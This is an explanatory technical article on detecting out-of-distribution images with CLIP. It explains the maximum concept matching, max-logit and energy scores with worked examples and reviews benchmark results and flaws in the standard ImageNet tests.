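# Maximum concept matching, max-logit and energy scores for detecting out-of-distribution images with CLIP

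## What does it mean for CLIP to reject an unfamiliar image?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an input belongs to none of the classes a classifier can choose from. Most image classifiers assign every image a class from a fixed list, even when none of the classes fits. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driving system that meets an unidentified obstacle. The system should alert the driver rather than classify the obstacle as an ordinary object. A detector either accepts the image and keeps the classifier's answer, or rejects the image as belonging to none of the classes.

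CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, changed how researchers build out-of-distribution detectors because it can sort images by any list of class names without training on examples of those classes. Maximum concept matching, max-logit and the energy score are three ways to turn CLIP's output into a decision to accept or reject an image.

### How CLIP classifies

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) consists of two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder turns a short text into a vector of the same length, 512 numbers in the widely used version CLIP-B/16. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two networks together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. To cover a broad range of subjects, they built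 a list of 500,000 queries, starting from the common words of English Wikipedia, then searched for pairs whose text contained one of the queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each.

CLIP's training is contrastive, meaning that the model learns to match captions with images rather than to produce captions. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs and compares every image with every text, roughly a billion combinations. The comparison uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Training raises the similarity of true pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones. The objective depends on how high a true pair scores relative to the mismatched pairs in its batch, and sets no absolute value that a good match must reach.

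To classify images with the trained model, a user writes down K class names and puts each into a prompt such as "A photo of a {label}." The sentence frame helps because single words are rare as captions on the web; on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points of accuracy from it. The text encoder turns the K prompts into K vectors, which the user can store and reuse. A new image then yields one vector and K cosine similarities, s_1 to s_K, and the predicted class is the one whose text lies closest. If the user wants probabilities, a softmax supplies them:

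p_k = exp(s_k/τ) / [exp(s_1/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)]

The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. CLIP learned τ during training, and the released models multiply similarities by 100, which means τ = 0.01. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet in this way, matching the original ResNet-50 image classifier without using any of the 1.28 million labelled ImageNet examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

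CLIP's zero-shot classification procedure cannot return "none of these". Suppose the labels are bird, cat and dog, the photograph shows a tree, and its similarities to the labels are 0.19, 0.17 and 0.16 (invented figures). The procedure labels the tree as a bird because that similarity is highest. A softmax at τ = 0.01 makes the wrong label look more certain, giving bird 84%, cat 11% and dog 4%. The probabilities must add up to one over the listed labels, so none is left for anything else. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022), which introduced maximum concept matching, also uses a tree labelled as a bird as its opening illustration.

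### The user's list draws the line

An image is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the classes the user has named, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise.

"Out-of-distribution" originally meant something slightly different. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, asked whether a test example came from a different distribution than the classifier's training data. When a network learns ten classes from pictures of those classes, its training data and its class list cover the same things. CLIP's pretraining data cover an enormous range of things, while the user's list may have only ten entries. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, therefore define the task for CLIP as finding images that belong to none of the class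 texts the user provides, regardless of what was in the pretraining data.

If the list holds ten breeds of dog, a photograph of a cat is OOD, even though captioned photographs of cats are common on the internet. If the user adds "cat" to the list, the same photograph becomes ID without any retraining. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) singles out this flexibility as a feature of zero-shot CLIP. "Unlisted" is therefore a more exact word than "unfamiliar" for the images a detector ought to reject.

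An image can also be ID when CLIP handles that kind of image poorly. For example, a satellite image of farmland is ID if farmland is on the list, although Radford and colleagues found CLIP quite weak at classifying satellite images. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "zero-shot shift" for cases where the listed classes are far from what CLIP handles well. It also distinguishes a change of style from a change of class. A pencil drawing of a listed dog breed is still ID, so rejecting it is a mistake.

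Some OOD images are harder to detect than others. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) explains the usual division into near and far OOD using CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 everyday classes. Photographs of house numbers are far OOD because they hardly resemble any of those classes. Pictures from the sister set CIFAR-10 are near OOD because its trucks and cats are not among the 100 classes but look much like the vehicles and mammals that are.

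Defining ID and OOD by labels also does not guarantee that the images look different. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (de la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) reports finding the same igloo photograph in both ImageNet and Places, a collection of scenes that benchmarks routinely use as a source of far OOD images. The two copies differ only in how the file was encoded, so a score could place them on opposite sides of the threshold only by responding to the encoding. One verified duplicate does not show how common the problem is, but it does mean that some errors on a benchmark come from the benchmark's data rather than from the score being tested.

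The meaning of "zero-shot" has also shifted. Radford and colleagues used it for classification on datasets the model hadn't been specifically trained on. Miyai and colleagues use it in OOD detection for methods that know the ID classes only by name and use no ID images, either in training or when scoring a test image.

### Scores, thresholds and two measures of error

A detector of this kind computes a single number, the score, from the image's similarities to the class texts. A higher score means the image is more likely to be in-distribution. The detector accepts images that score at or above a threshold and rejects the rest. An accepted image then receives the label of its closest text.

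A higher threshold rejects more OOD images, but it also wrongly rejects more ID images. Researchers mostly report two metrics that handle this trade-off differently. To see how they work, suppose we score 100 ID images and 100 OOD images.

FPR95 is the percentage of OOD images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID images pass, so lower is better. If 95 of the 100 ID images and 30 of the 100 OOD images pass, FPR95 is 30%. FPR stands for "false positive rate". Here "positive" means ID, so a false positive is an OOD image that the detector wrongly accepts.

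AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) uses no threshold. Pairing every ID image with every OOD image makes 10,000 pairs, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the ID image has the higher score. If there are 9,200 such pairs, AUROC is 92%. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe AUROC as the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

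AUROC and FPR95 can rank detectors differently because AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas FPR95 uses a single threshold that depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID images. Neither metric accounts for how rare OOD images are in practice. In a stream of 10,000 images, 100 of them OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 30% would correctly reject 70 OOD images and wrongly reject 495 ID images at that threshold, so about seven in eight rejections would be false alarms. The metrics also don't measure whether accepted images get the right label. In tests by De la Jara and colleagues, CLIP correctly classified only 38.43% of the images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They warn that better rejection alone does not make such a classifier ready for use.

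A zero-shot score may need only class names, but setting a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images requires some ID images. Benchmarks set the threshold on the same ID test images on which they report the result, so exactly 95% pass by construction. A deployed system can't set its threshold on the images it will later receive, so for that situation De la Jara and colleagues use 1,000 separate ID images, which need no labels. Because of ordinary sampling error, a threshold set on 100 images will typically miss the intended 95% by about two percentage points, and one set on 1,000 images by less than one. A larger risk is that the sample differs from the images the system later receives, for instance in lighting or camera, which increasing the sample size would not fix.

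*TTL* (2026) avoids collecting ID images by adopting an earlier technique that sets the threshold from an unlabelled stream of test images. If the stream mixes ID and OOD images, their scores tend to form two humps, and the method picks the cut-off that makes the scores on each side vary as little as possible around their own average. The method depends on both humps being present, so in a stream with hardly any OOD images, it could split the ID images into two groups.

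### From trained classifiers to class names alone

The simplest score, maximum softmax probability (MSP), is older than CLIP. In a 2017 conference paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel, whom Li and colleagues credit with formally introducing the term "out-of-distribution detection", used an ordinary trained classifier's largest softmax probability as the score. They showed that this probability is a poor measure of confidence. When they fed random noise to a digit classifier, it gave its top digit a probability of 91% on average. But real digits tended to get even higher probabilities, so the score was still useful for ranking and separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%. MSP became the standard baseline, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still called it nontrivial to surpass.

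In the first detector built on CLIP, Fort and colleagues gave the model the names of both the ID and OOD classes, ran one softmax over all of them, and used the total probability on the ID names as the score. The OOD names are essential because without them the total is always one. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, AUROC was 69.49% when CLIP had only the CIFAR-100 names and 94.68% when it also had the CIFAR-10 names. The method is reasonable for the cases Fort and colleagues presented it for, where the names of likely outliers are known but no pictures of them are available, although a user who could list everything that might turn up would have much less need of a detector.

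*Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes ZOC, a system meant to work without that advance knowledge by generating the second list separately for each image. ZOC adds a text generator to CLIP's image encoder and trains it on a large set of captioned photographs. For each test image, the generator produces words, and ZOC computes one softmax over these words and the ID names. It marks the image as OOD if the generated words have a high total probability. This can work even if the generated words don't include the correct name. In one example, the picture shows a boat and "boat" is not among the generated words, but related words still take enough probability from the ID names for ZOC to mark the image as OOD.

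Averaged over five benchmark tasks, ZOC reached an AUROC of 91.0%, compared with 87.3% for MSP on plain CLIP. However, ZOC requires training and running an extra network, and Miyai and colleagues point out that the generator may fail to produce effective candidates when the ID list is very long. ZOC also had trouble with near OOD images. It often classified photographs of tractors as ID because the list contained "school bus" and "go-kart".

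Ming and colleagues dropped the second list in 2022. Maximum concept matching (MCM) takes the largest softmax value over the K named classes, so it needs no OOD names, generator or further training. The plain CLIP baseline in the ZOC comparison had already done this. MCM uses the same formula but raises the temperature from the 0.01 that CLIP uses for classification to 1 in most of the experiments.

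## How are the maximum concept matching, max-logit and energy scores computed?

All of these scores are computed from the same K cosine similarities between an image and the class texts. Switching from one score to another changes one line of arithmetic and leaves CLIP unchanged.

### From class names to a decision

1. Write one prompt for each class. Ming and colleagues used "this is a photo of a" followed by the class name.
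2. Run the K prompts through the text encoder and divide each resulting vector by its own length, so that every vector has length one.
3. Run the test image through the image encoder and rescale its vector in the same way.
4. Multiply the image vector by each text vector, entry by entry, and add up the products. For vectors of length one, this sum is the cosine similarity, so the step yields s_1 to s_K.
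5. Turn the K similarities into a single score.
6. Compare the score with the threshold. An accepted image gets the label with the highest similarity.

The methods differ only in step 5. Step 6 always takes the label from the similarities, so the choice of score affects which images are accepted but not the labels they get.

### The formulas

Max-logit is the highest similarity:

max-logit = max_k s_k

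A logit is a classifier's raw output before the softmax. CLIP's logit is 100 times the cosine similarity, according to *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). Multiplying every similarity by 100 doesn't change the order of the images, so max-logit can use the cosine similarity itself. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) proposed max-logit for ordinary classifiers. It claims that max-logit is a consistently strong baseline on large-scale tasks, but not that the formula is mathematically new.

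MCM is the largest softmax value:

MCM = max_k exp(s_k/τ) / [exp(s_1/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)], usually with τ = 1

For zero-shot CLIP, MSP is the same formula at CLIP's own temperature, τ = 0.01.

The energy score keeps only the denominator of that fraction and takes its natural logarithm:

energy = τ log[exp(s_1/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)]

In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) adapted this quantity from free energy in physics. Free energy has a minus sign in front and is lower for familiar inputs, so they reversed the sign to make ID images score higher. The formula above already includes this reversal.

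The energy score behaves like a softened maximum. It is at least the highest similarity and at most τ log K above it. With K = 1,000 classes, the gap is at most 0.07 at τ = 0.01 but can reach 6.9 at τ = 1, far more than the maximum cosine similarity of 1.

### Two images worked by hand

Suppose the list holds four breeds of dog. Image A shows one of the breeds, so it is ID, and its similarities are 0.27, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18. Image B shows a wolf, which is OOD but resembles all four breeds about equally. Its similarities are 0.28, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.26. (The figures are invented.)

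At τ = 1, the exponentials for A are 1.310, 1.221, 1.209 and 1.197, which add up to about 4.94. MCM is 1.310/4.94 = 0.265, and energy is log 4.94 = 1.597. For B, the exponentials are 1.323, 1.310, 1.310 and 1.297, which add up to 5.24, so MCM is 0.253 and energy is 1.656.

| Score | Image A (ID) | Image B (OOD) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-logit | 0.27 | 0.28 | B |
| Energy, τ = 1 | 1.597 | 1.656 | B |
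| MCM, τ = 1 | 0.265 | 0.253 | A |
| MSP, τ = 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.534 | A |

An MCM threshold of 0.26 accepts the dog and rejects the wolf. No max-logit threshold can do that, because any threshold low enough to accept the dog also accepts the wolf.

A low temperature magnifies small differences in similarity, as the MSP row shows. Dividing by 0.01 turns A's two highest similarities into 27 and 20, and exp(27) is about 1,100 times exp(20). B's two highest become 28 and 27, and exp(28) is only about 2.7 times exp(27).

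### How the scores are related

The sum in MCM's denominator equals exp(energy/τ), and its numerator equals exp(max-logit/τ). Taking the logarithm of the fraction and multiplying by τ gives

τ log(MCM) = max-logit − energy

For image A at τ = 1, the left side is log 0.2653 = −1.327 and the right side is 0.27 − 1.597 = −1.327. Taking a logarithm and multiplying by a positive number both preserve order, so ranking images by MCM is the same as ranking them by max-logit minus energy if MCM and energy use the same temperature.

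MCM measures the best match relative to all the matches. If an image becomes more similar to one of the other classes while its best similarity stays the same, its energy rises, its MCM falls and its max-logit does not change. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, describe this as a difference of sign, with energy adding the other logits and MSP subtracting them. When they compared the scores on ordinary classifiers with ImageNet as ID, each had the lowest FPR95 on one network: MSP on ResNet-50d (77.82%), energy on MobileNetV3 (64.33%) and max-logit on Swin Transformer (47.94%). So we can't use the identity alone to predict which score will separate ID from OOD images best on a given model.

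Liu and colleagues derived the identity for ordinary classifiers at τ = 1 and saw it as a reason to avoid the softmax. In their example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 receives one ID image and one photograph of a house number. The largest softmax values, 1.0 and 0.99, barely distinguish the two images, while the energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11. The overall level of the logits was informative, but the softmax cancelled it. In the dog and wolf example, the same cancellation helps because the wolf's similarities are all higher.

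The cancellation is exact. Take a third image, C, whose similarities are all 0.05 lower than A's: 0.22, 0.15, 0.14 and 0.13. Its MCM is still 0.265, although its max-logit has dropped from 0.27 to 0.22. De la Jara and colleagues use the word "level" for how high the best similarity is in absolute terms and "sharpness" for how far it stands above the average over all named classes. They prove that MCM ignores any shift shared by all the similarities, and that when τ is much larger than the spread of the similarities,

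MCM ≈ 1/K + (max-logit − average similarity)/(Kτ)

This follows because exp(x) is close to 1 + x when x is small. Subtracting the image's average similarity from each of its similarities makes the denominator roughly K and the numerator roughly 1 + sharpness/τ. Image A's average similarity is 0.21, so the approximation gives 0.25 + 0.06/4 = 0.265. B's average is 0.27, which gives 0.25 + 0.01/4 = 0.2525. At its usual temperature, MCM is therefore in practice a measure of sharpness. On their core benchmarks, De la Jara and colleagues found that the FPR95 of MCM differed by less than 0.2 percentage points from that of the difference between the highest and the average similarity.

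### Why the values sit just above 1/K

MCM is the largest of K softmax values that add up to one, so it is at least 1/K. At τ = 1, it can't be much higher than that, because CLIP's similarities differ so little. If one of 100 classes has a similarity 0.1 above the other 99, which are all equal, MCM is 0.011. Even if the similarity were 1 for one class and −1 for the other 99, the most extreme case cosines allow, MCM would only be 0.069.

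Consistent with this arithmetic, Ming and colleagues estimate that, with 100 ImageNet classes as ID, the threshold accepting 95% of ID images is about 0.26 for the raw maximum similarity and about 0.011 for MCM. An MCM score can only be interpreted relative to the scores of other images under the same class list, so 0.011 does not mean a 1.1% chance that an image is ID. With 1,000 classes, typical scores are around 0.001, and rounding them to three decimal places would erase most of the differences the detector relies on.

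The threshold also has to change with the class list. If a user doubles a list of 100 classes to 200, MCM values fall to around 0.0055, and a detector with the old threshold of 0.011 would reject almost every image.

MSP values don't give the probability that an image is ID either, although they look more like probabilities. Image B's 0.534 is CLIP's probability for the top breed, assuming the picture shows one of the four. It doesn't measure whether that assumption is true, and the assumption is false for the wolf.

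### One name for several calculations

The literature uses these names inconsistently, and the differences are large enough to mislead a reader who compares results across papers.

Ming and Li (2023), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, define MSP as MCM at CLIP's default temperature, which they give as 100 for CLIP-B/16. But CLIP multiplies the similarities by 100, while the paper's formula divides them by τ, so the matching value is τ = 0.01. Using τ = 100 would give 0.25015 for image A and 0.25003 for image B, because the softmax would be almost flat, whereas CLIP's own is very steep.

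*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) analyses only one of MCM and MSP because, according to a footnote, they compute their scores in equivalent ways. The formulas are equivalent, but the usual temperatures differ, so image A scores 0.265 with MCM and 0.999 with MSP. The temperature can also change how images rank, because at 0.01 the score depends mostly on the gap between the highest and second-highest similarities, and at 1 it depends mostly on the gap between the highest similarity and the average. De la Jara and colleagues report MSP and MCM separately in their main audit but treat them as equal in a figure about the number of classes.

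"MSP" can also refer to a detector that isn't zero-shot. In their main ImageNet comparison, Ming and colleagues compute the MSP and energy scores for CLIP from a classification layer that they trained with labelled images on top of CLIP's image encoder. These scores don't use the class texts, so we can't use them to judge how the formulas above would perform with CLIP's similarities.

For the energy score, "τ = 1" is ambiguous. De la Jara and colleagues apply the formula at τ = 1 to the cosine similarities. Applying it instead to CLIP's logits, which already contain the factor of 100, gives 100 times the energy at τ = 0.01. After division by 100, that version gives 0.270 for image A and 0.286 for image B, so it stays close to max-logit.

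Ming and Li call max-logit the maximum similarity score, and Ming and colleagues describe the same score as maximum concept matching (MCM) without softmax.

### Averaging several prompts

The wording of the prompts affects every similarity and therefore every score. To reduce the dependence on any one wording, a user can write several prompts for each class, such as "A photo of a beagle" and "A blurry photo of a beagle", then average their text vectors and rescale the average to length one. Before the rescaling, an image's similarity to the averaged vector is the average of its similarities to the separate prompts.

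Ming and colleagues tested this with five templates: "A photo of a", "A blurry photo of a", "A photo of many", "A photo of the large" and "A photo of the small". With the larger model CLIP-L and ImageNet's 1,000 classes as ID, the average FPR95 of MCM fell from 38.17% to 35.23%. The five templates did slightly better than the 80 that Radford and colleagues had written for ImageNet, so adding more templates does not necessarily help. Averaging also improved the classification of ID images, by about 2% with CLIP-B and 3% with CLIP-L.

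Averaging the prompts adds no computation when the detector runs, because each class still has a single vector and a new image still needs only K comparisons. Encoding the text takes five times as much computation, but this happens only when the user sets up the class list. The user must set the threshold again with the new vectors, because the averaged prompts also shift the scores of ID images.

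## How well does maximum concept matching do on the standard tests?

The usual test takes the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k as the ID list and ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as the ID images. The OOD images come from four collections:

- iNaturalist: 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species
- SUN: scenes from 50 categories
- Places: 9,822 scenes from 50 categories
- Textures: 5,640 pictures sorted by 47 patterns, such as striped or bubbly

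Rui Huang and Yixuan Li chose the iNaturalist, SUN and Places subsets in 2021, aiming for categories that do not appear in ImageNet-1k.

### The 2022 results on ImageNet

Ming and colleagues compared MCM on CLIP-B/16 with detectors trained on labelled ImageNet images. The source columns give FPR95 in per cent.

| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
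| MCM, no training | 30.91 | 37.59 | 44.69 | 57.77 | 42.74 | 90.77 |
| MOS | 9.28 | 40.63 | 49.54 | 60.43 | 39.97 | 90.11 |
| Fine-tuned vision transformer | 15.07 | 54.12 | 57.99 | 53.32 | 45.12 | 88.25 |
| Energy, trained layer on CLIP-B/16 | 21.59 | 34.28 | 36.64 | 51.18 | 35.92 | 92.26 |
| MSP, trained layer on CLIP-B/16 | 40.89 | 65.81 | 67.90 | 64.96 | 59.89 | 82.04 |

MOS is Huang and Li's own detector, which fine-tunes an image classifier. The vision transformer row follows a method by Fort and colleagues.

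MCM came close to these trained systems when given only a list of class names, which was notable at the time. Ming and colleagues stress that MCM beat MOS by 1.38 points of AUROC, but that figure is for the larger model, CLIP-L. With CLIP-B/16, MCM led by 0.66 points and MOS had the lower FPR95.

The energy score on a trained layer did better than MCM on all four sources and both metrics. The trained layer also classified 79.39% of the ID images correctly, compared with 67.01% for zero-shot CLIP-B/16. Users with plenty of labelled images already had a better option than MCM in 2022, so the case for MCM was strongest for users without them.

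### Short lists of classes

MCM made few errors when the class list covered one narrow subject. Against the same four OOD sources, its average FPR95 was 0.08% for car models, 1.70% for cat and dog breeds, 1.86% for 101 dishes and 7.09% for 200 bird species. Fine-tuning CLIP on the food images raised its classification accuracy from 86.3% to 92.5% but barely improved detection. The fine-tuned model reached an AUROC of 99.5% with the MSP score, compared with 99.4% for MCM without fine-tuning.

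These tests are easy because landscapes, plants and patterns look nothing like cars or plates of food. The number of class names also seems to matter. The average FPR95 was 0.33% with 10 ImageNet classes as ID, 2.60% with 20, 32.58% with 100, and 42.74% with all 1,000, as shown in the table. This is probably because each extra name gives an OOD image another chance of a good match.

### Tests with deliberately similar images

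Ming and colleagues also built a harder test from two small sets of ImageNet classes. ImageNet-10 imitates the classes of CIFAR-10 with sharper pictures, and includes a Siamese cat, a Swiss mountain dog, a horse, a sports car and a container ship. ImageNet-20 holds 20 other classes close to those ten in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Some, such as the timber wolf and the zebra, also look similar to classes in ImageNet-10, but the starfish and the balloon have no obvious counterpart there.

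With ImageNet-10 as ID and ImageNet-20 as OOD, MCM had an FPR95 of 5.00%, compared with 9.38% for MSP on a fine-tuned CLIP. With the roles reversed, the two were nearly level, at 12.91% for MCM and 12.51% for MSP. *OT-DETECTOR* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also reports 5.00% for MCM in the original direction, but 16.99% in reverse. Its prompt was slightly different, which may partly explain the higher figure.

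On a harder pairing, MCM's results depended heavily on which set was ID. With ImageNet-10 as ID and a random set of 100 ImageNet classes as OOD, MCM wrongly accepted 2.29% of the OOD images. With the two sets swapped, it wrongly accepted 66.37%.

Part of that failure may come from the data. Ansari, Wang and Xiong (2025) noticed in *NegRefine* that the "race car" class in the larger set contains images identical to some in the "sports car" class of ImageNet-10. No detector can accept one copy and reject the other. But after they removed "race car", the three other detectors they tried still wrongly accepted 41% to 53% of the OOD images, so the duplicates can't be the main difficulty.

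Another test checks whether a detector relies on the background. The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water, and the ID classes are waterbird and landbird. Most of the waterbirds appear over water, so a classifier can do well by using the scenery. The OOD images are land and water scenes without birds, taken from the Places dataset. A detector that relies on the scenery will accept them as ID.

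MCM had an FPR95 of 5.87% on this test, compared with 39.57% for MSP on a fine-tuned CLIP. Ming and colleagues attribute the difference to fine-tuning, which exposed the model to the link between birds and backgrounds. A Mahalanobis score did better than both, at 2.21%. This score doesn't use the class texts. It averages the vectors of each class's training images, then measures how far a new image's vector is from the nearest average, allowing for how widely the training vectors spread in each direction.

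The Mahalanobis score may have done best because it was fitted to the pasted images, so it could use any visual difference between them and ordinary landscapes. Its advantage did not carry over to the other tests. With ImageNet-10 as ID and ImageNet-20 as OOD, its FPR95 was 78.32%, and on the full ImageNet test its average AUROC was 73.14%, against 90.77% for MCM.

### Faults in the ImageNet test

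The ImageNet test assumes that no OOD image shows an ImageNet class. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked this in *In or Out?* by inspecting 400 random images from each of 12 OOD collections. They counted an image as ID if an object from any of the 1,000 classes was visible anywhere in it. By that standard, 59.5% of the Places images, 25.6% of the Textures images and 2.5% of the iNaturalist images were ID. Ansari and colleagues extended the check to SUN and found that 26.2% of the images were ID.

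Some of the overlap is in the categories themselves. Places has a category for hayfields, and ImageNet has a class for hay. The underwater pictures in Places mostly show coral reefs or scuba divers, which are both ImageNet classes. Other overlaps are visible only in individual pictures. For example, the striped pictures in Textures often show zebras.

Because of this overlap, the benchmark can penalise the better model. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, but the benchmark counted this as an error because the detector accepted the image. An older network, ResNet-50, mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that the detector rejected the image, which the benchmark counted as a success.

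A detector that followed this definition of ID perfectly would still accept about 95% of the Places images that contain a listed object, so its FPR95 on Places would be about 57%, based on the hand counts. MCM's FPR95 was 44.69%. If the sample is representative, MCM must have rejected roughly a quarter or more of the Places images that contain a listed object, and the benchmark counted those rejections as correct.

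Averaged over the four sources, the same calculation gives a floor of about 27%. Liu, Tang and colleagues report 23.65% for their own detector and 25.40% for NegLabel, a zero-shot method that adds a large vocabulary of words for things not on the list. Both are below the floor, so a further drop on this test would not clearly mean better detection. The floor depends on the definition of ID, because a user who cares only about the main subject might want the detector to reject a picture of the sky with a small aeroplane in it.

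The igloo photograph that appears in both Places and ImageNet is a more literal overlap. To see whether visual closeness went beyond a few hand-picked pairs, De la Jara and colleagues split the ImageNet validation images into two halves, each with 25 images per class, and used one as a gallery. For every image in the other half, and for 5,000 images from each of the four OOD sources, they used CLIP-B/16 to find the highest cosine similarity to any gallery image. This comparison uses only images, not class names.

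At the threshold that accepts 95% of the held-out ImageNet images, the probe also accepted between 93.7% and 99.3% of the OOD images, depending on the source. At this threshold, it therefore rejects supposedly far OOD images hardly more often than ImageNet images.

Over 93% of the iNaturalist images passed, but the hand check found listed objects in only 2.5% of them, so the result does not mean that nearly all the OOD images are duplicates or show ImageNet classes. MCM, which uses the same image encoder together with the class names, rejected more than half of the images from these sources, so the result also does not mean that CLIP can't tell the collections apart. De la Jara and colleagues present the probe as a diagnostic of visual similarity, not as an estimate of the number of duplicates.

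### Near and far OOD measured separately

Because of these problems, De la Jara and colleagues used a newer benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, which has separate results for near and far OOD. Its far sources for ImageNet are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. OpenImage-O is a varied collection, and the hand check found listed objects in 4.9% of its images.

One of its near sources is SSB-hard, whose categories lie close to ImageNet's in WordNet. The other is NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues built it as a clean replacement for the older collections. They inspected every image themselves, using a classifier's top five predictions as a reminder of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and removed any image that showed or might show an object from those classes.

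The table shows MCM's FPR95 from three separate measurements. *ClusterMine* (2025) used a much larger CLIP model, ViT-H, and a version of Textures without four overlapping patterns.

| OOD source | Type | De la Jara and colleagues, CLIP-B/16 | Ansari and colleagues, CLIP-B/16 | *ClusterMine*, CLIP ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | 88.7 | – | – |
| NINCO | near | 79.9 | 79.33 | 49.00 |
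| Textures | far | 59.5 | – | 40.84 |
| OpenImage-O | far | 43.7 | 41.03 | 16.80 |
| iNaturalist | far | 31.9 | 32.20 | 16.15 |

The two measurements with CLIP-B/16 agree closely. De la Jara and colleagues report average error rates of 84.3% for near OOD and 45.0% for far OOD. They also reran the older four-source test and got 42.7%, nearly the same as in 2022, so the higher error rates come from the new images and not from a weaker implementation. The larger model makes fewer errors on every test set, but it still accepts three times as many NINCO images as iNaturalist images.

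A detector that guessed at random would have an FPR95 of 95%, so at this threshold MCM is only slightly better than guessing on SSB-hard. MCM can still partly distinguish near OOD images from ID ones. Ansari and colleagues measured an AUROC of 74.34% on NINCO, compared with 94.59% on iNaturalist. A user willing to reject many more ID images would therefore catch more of the near OOD ones.

MCM would still do poorly on near OOD without the hidden ID images. In the hand check, 41.6% of SSB-hard images were ID, although De la Jara and colleagues describe OpenOOD v1.5 as avoiding the known problems. Even if MCM accepted all of those ID images, it would have to accept about 81% of the truly OOD images to reach its overall rate of 88.7%. That is close to the 79.9% it accepts on NINCO, where inspectors had removed the ID images by hand.

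### Why near OOD is so much harder

MCM gives a high score to an image whose best match is much stronger than its average match. A far OOD image, such as a close-up of a pattern, often scores low because it matches no class much better than the others. An unlisted animal can still score high if it matches a listed relative far better than it matches the hundreds of tools, vehicles and buildings on the list.

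The dog and wolf from the earlier example show the effect. With only four dog breeds on the list, the dog's MCM score was 0.265 and the wolf's was 0.253, because the wolf resembled all four breeds about equally. Adding 996 unrelated classes, each with a similarity of 0.15 to both images (again an invented figure), lowers the average similarity to about 0.15 for both. The dog's best match of 0.27 is then 0.12 above the average, and the wolf's best match of 0.28 is 0.13 above it. MCM becomes 0.001127 for the dog and 0.001138 for the wolf, so any threshold that accepts the dog also accepts the wolf.

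CLIP's limited accuracy adds to the problem. CLIP-B/16 chooses the wrong class for about a third of ImageNet images, so the correct class often doesn't score clearly higher than similar classes on the list. When an ID image gets a lower MCM score than a near OOD image, no threshold can classify both correctly.

A shorter list of classes leaves an OOD image fewer similar classes to match. When De la Jara and colleagues used 200 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000, the FPR95 of MCM fell from 88.7% to 61.1% on SSB-hard and from 79.9% to 53.3% on NINCO. These near-OOD datasets were still much harder than iNaturalist, a far-OOD dataset, where the FPR95 was 6.0%.

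Other zero-shot detectors have the same weakness. In the comparison by Ansari and colleagues, NegLabel's extra vocabulary cut the FPR95 to 1.91% on iNaturalist, but the rate was still 68.70% on NINCO. Their own method, which removes unsuitable words from such a vocabulary, had an FPR95 of 61.96% on NINCO.

### OOD images from inside ImageNet

Images from a separate collection may differ from ImageNet in ways unrelated to their class, such as how people took or selected the photographs, and a detector could rely on those differences. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by taking its OOD images from ImageNet's own labelling mistakes.

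They started with 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators judged each image independently, using reverse image searches, a description from a language model and comparisons with similar ImageNet classes. A third annotator joined them to settle disagreements. They kept 655 images that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Another 962 turned out to show one of the 1,000 classes.

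On this set, Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight zero-shot models with seven scores each, including max-logit and energy. The lowest FPR95 of any combination was 87.0%. The score they call MCM uses τ = 0.01 and is called MSP in this report, so the result does not directly measure MCM at its usual temperature of 1.

Earlier tests counted these 655 images as ID. This probably had little effect on the thresholds, because the images make up only 1.3% of the validation set and the detectors accept most of them.

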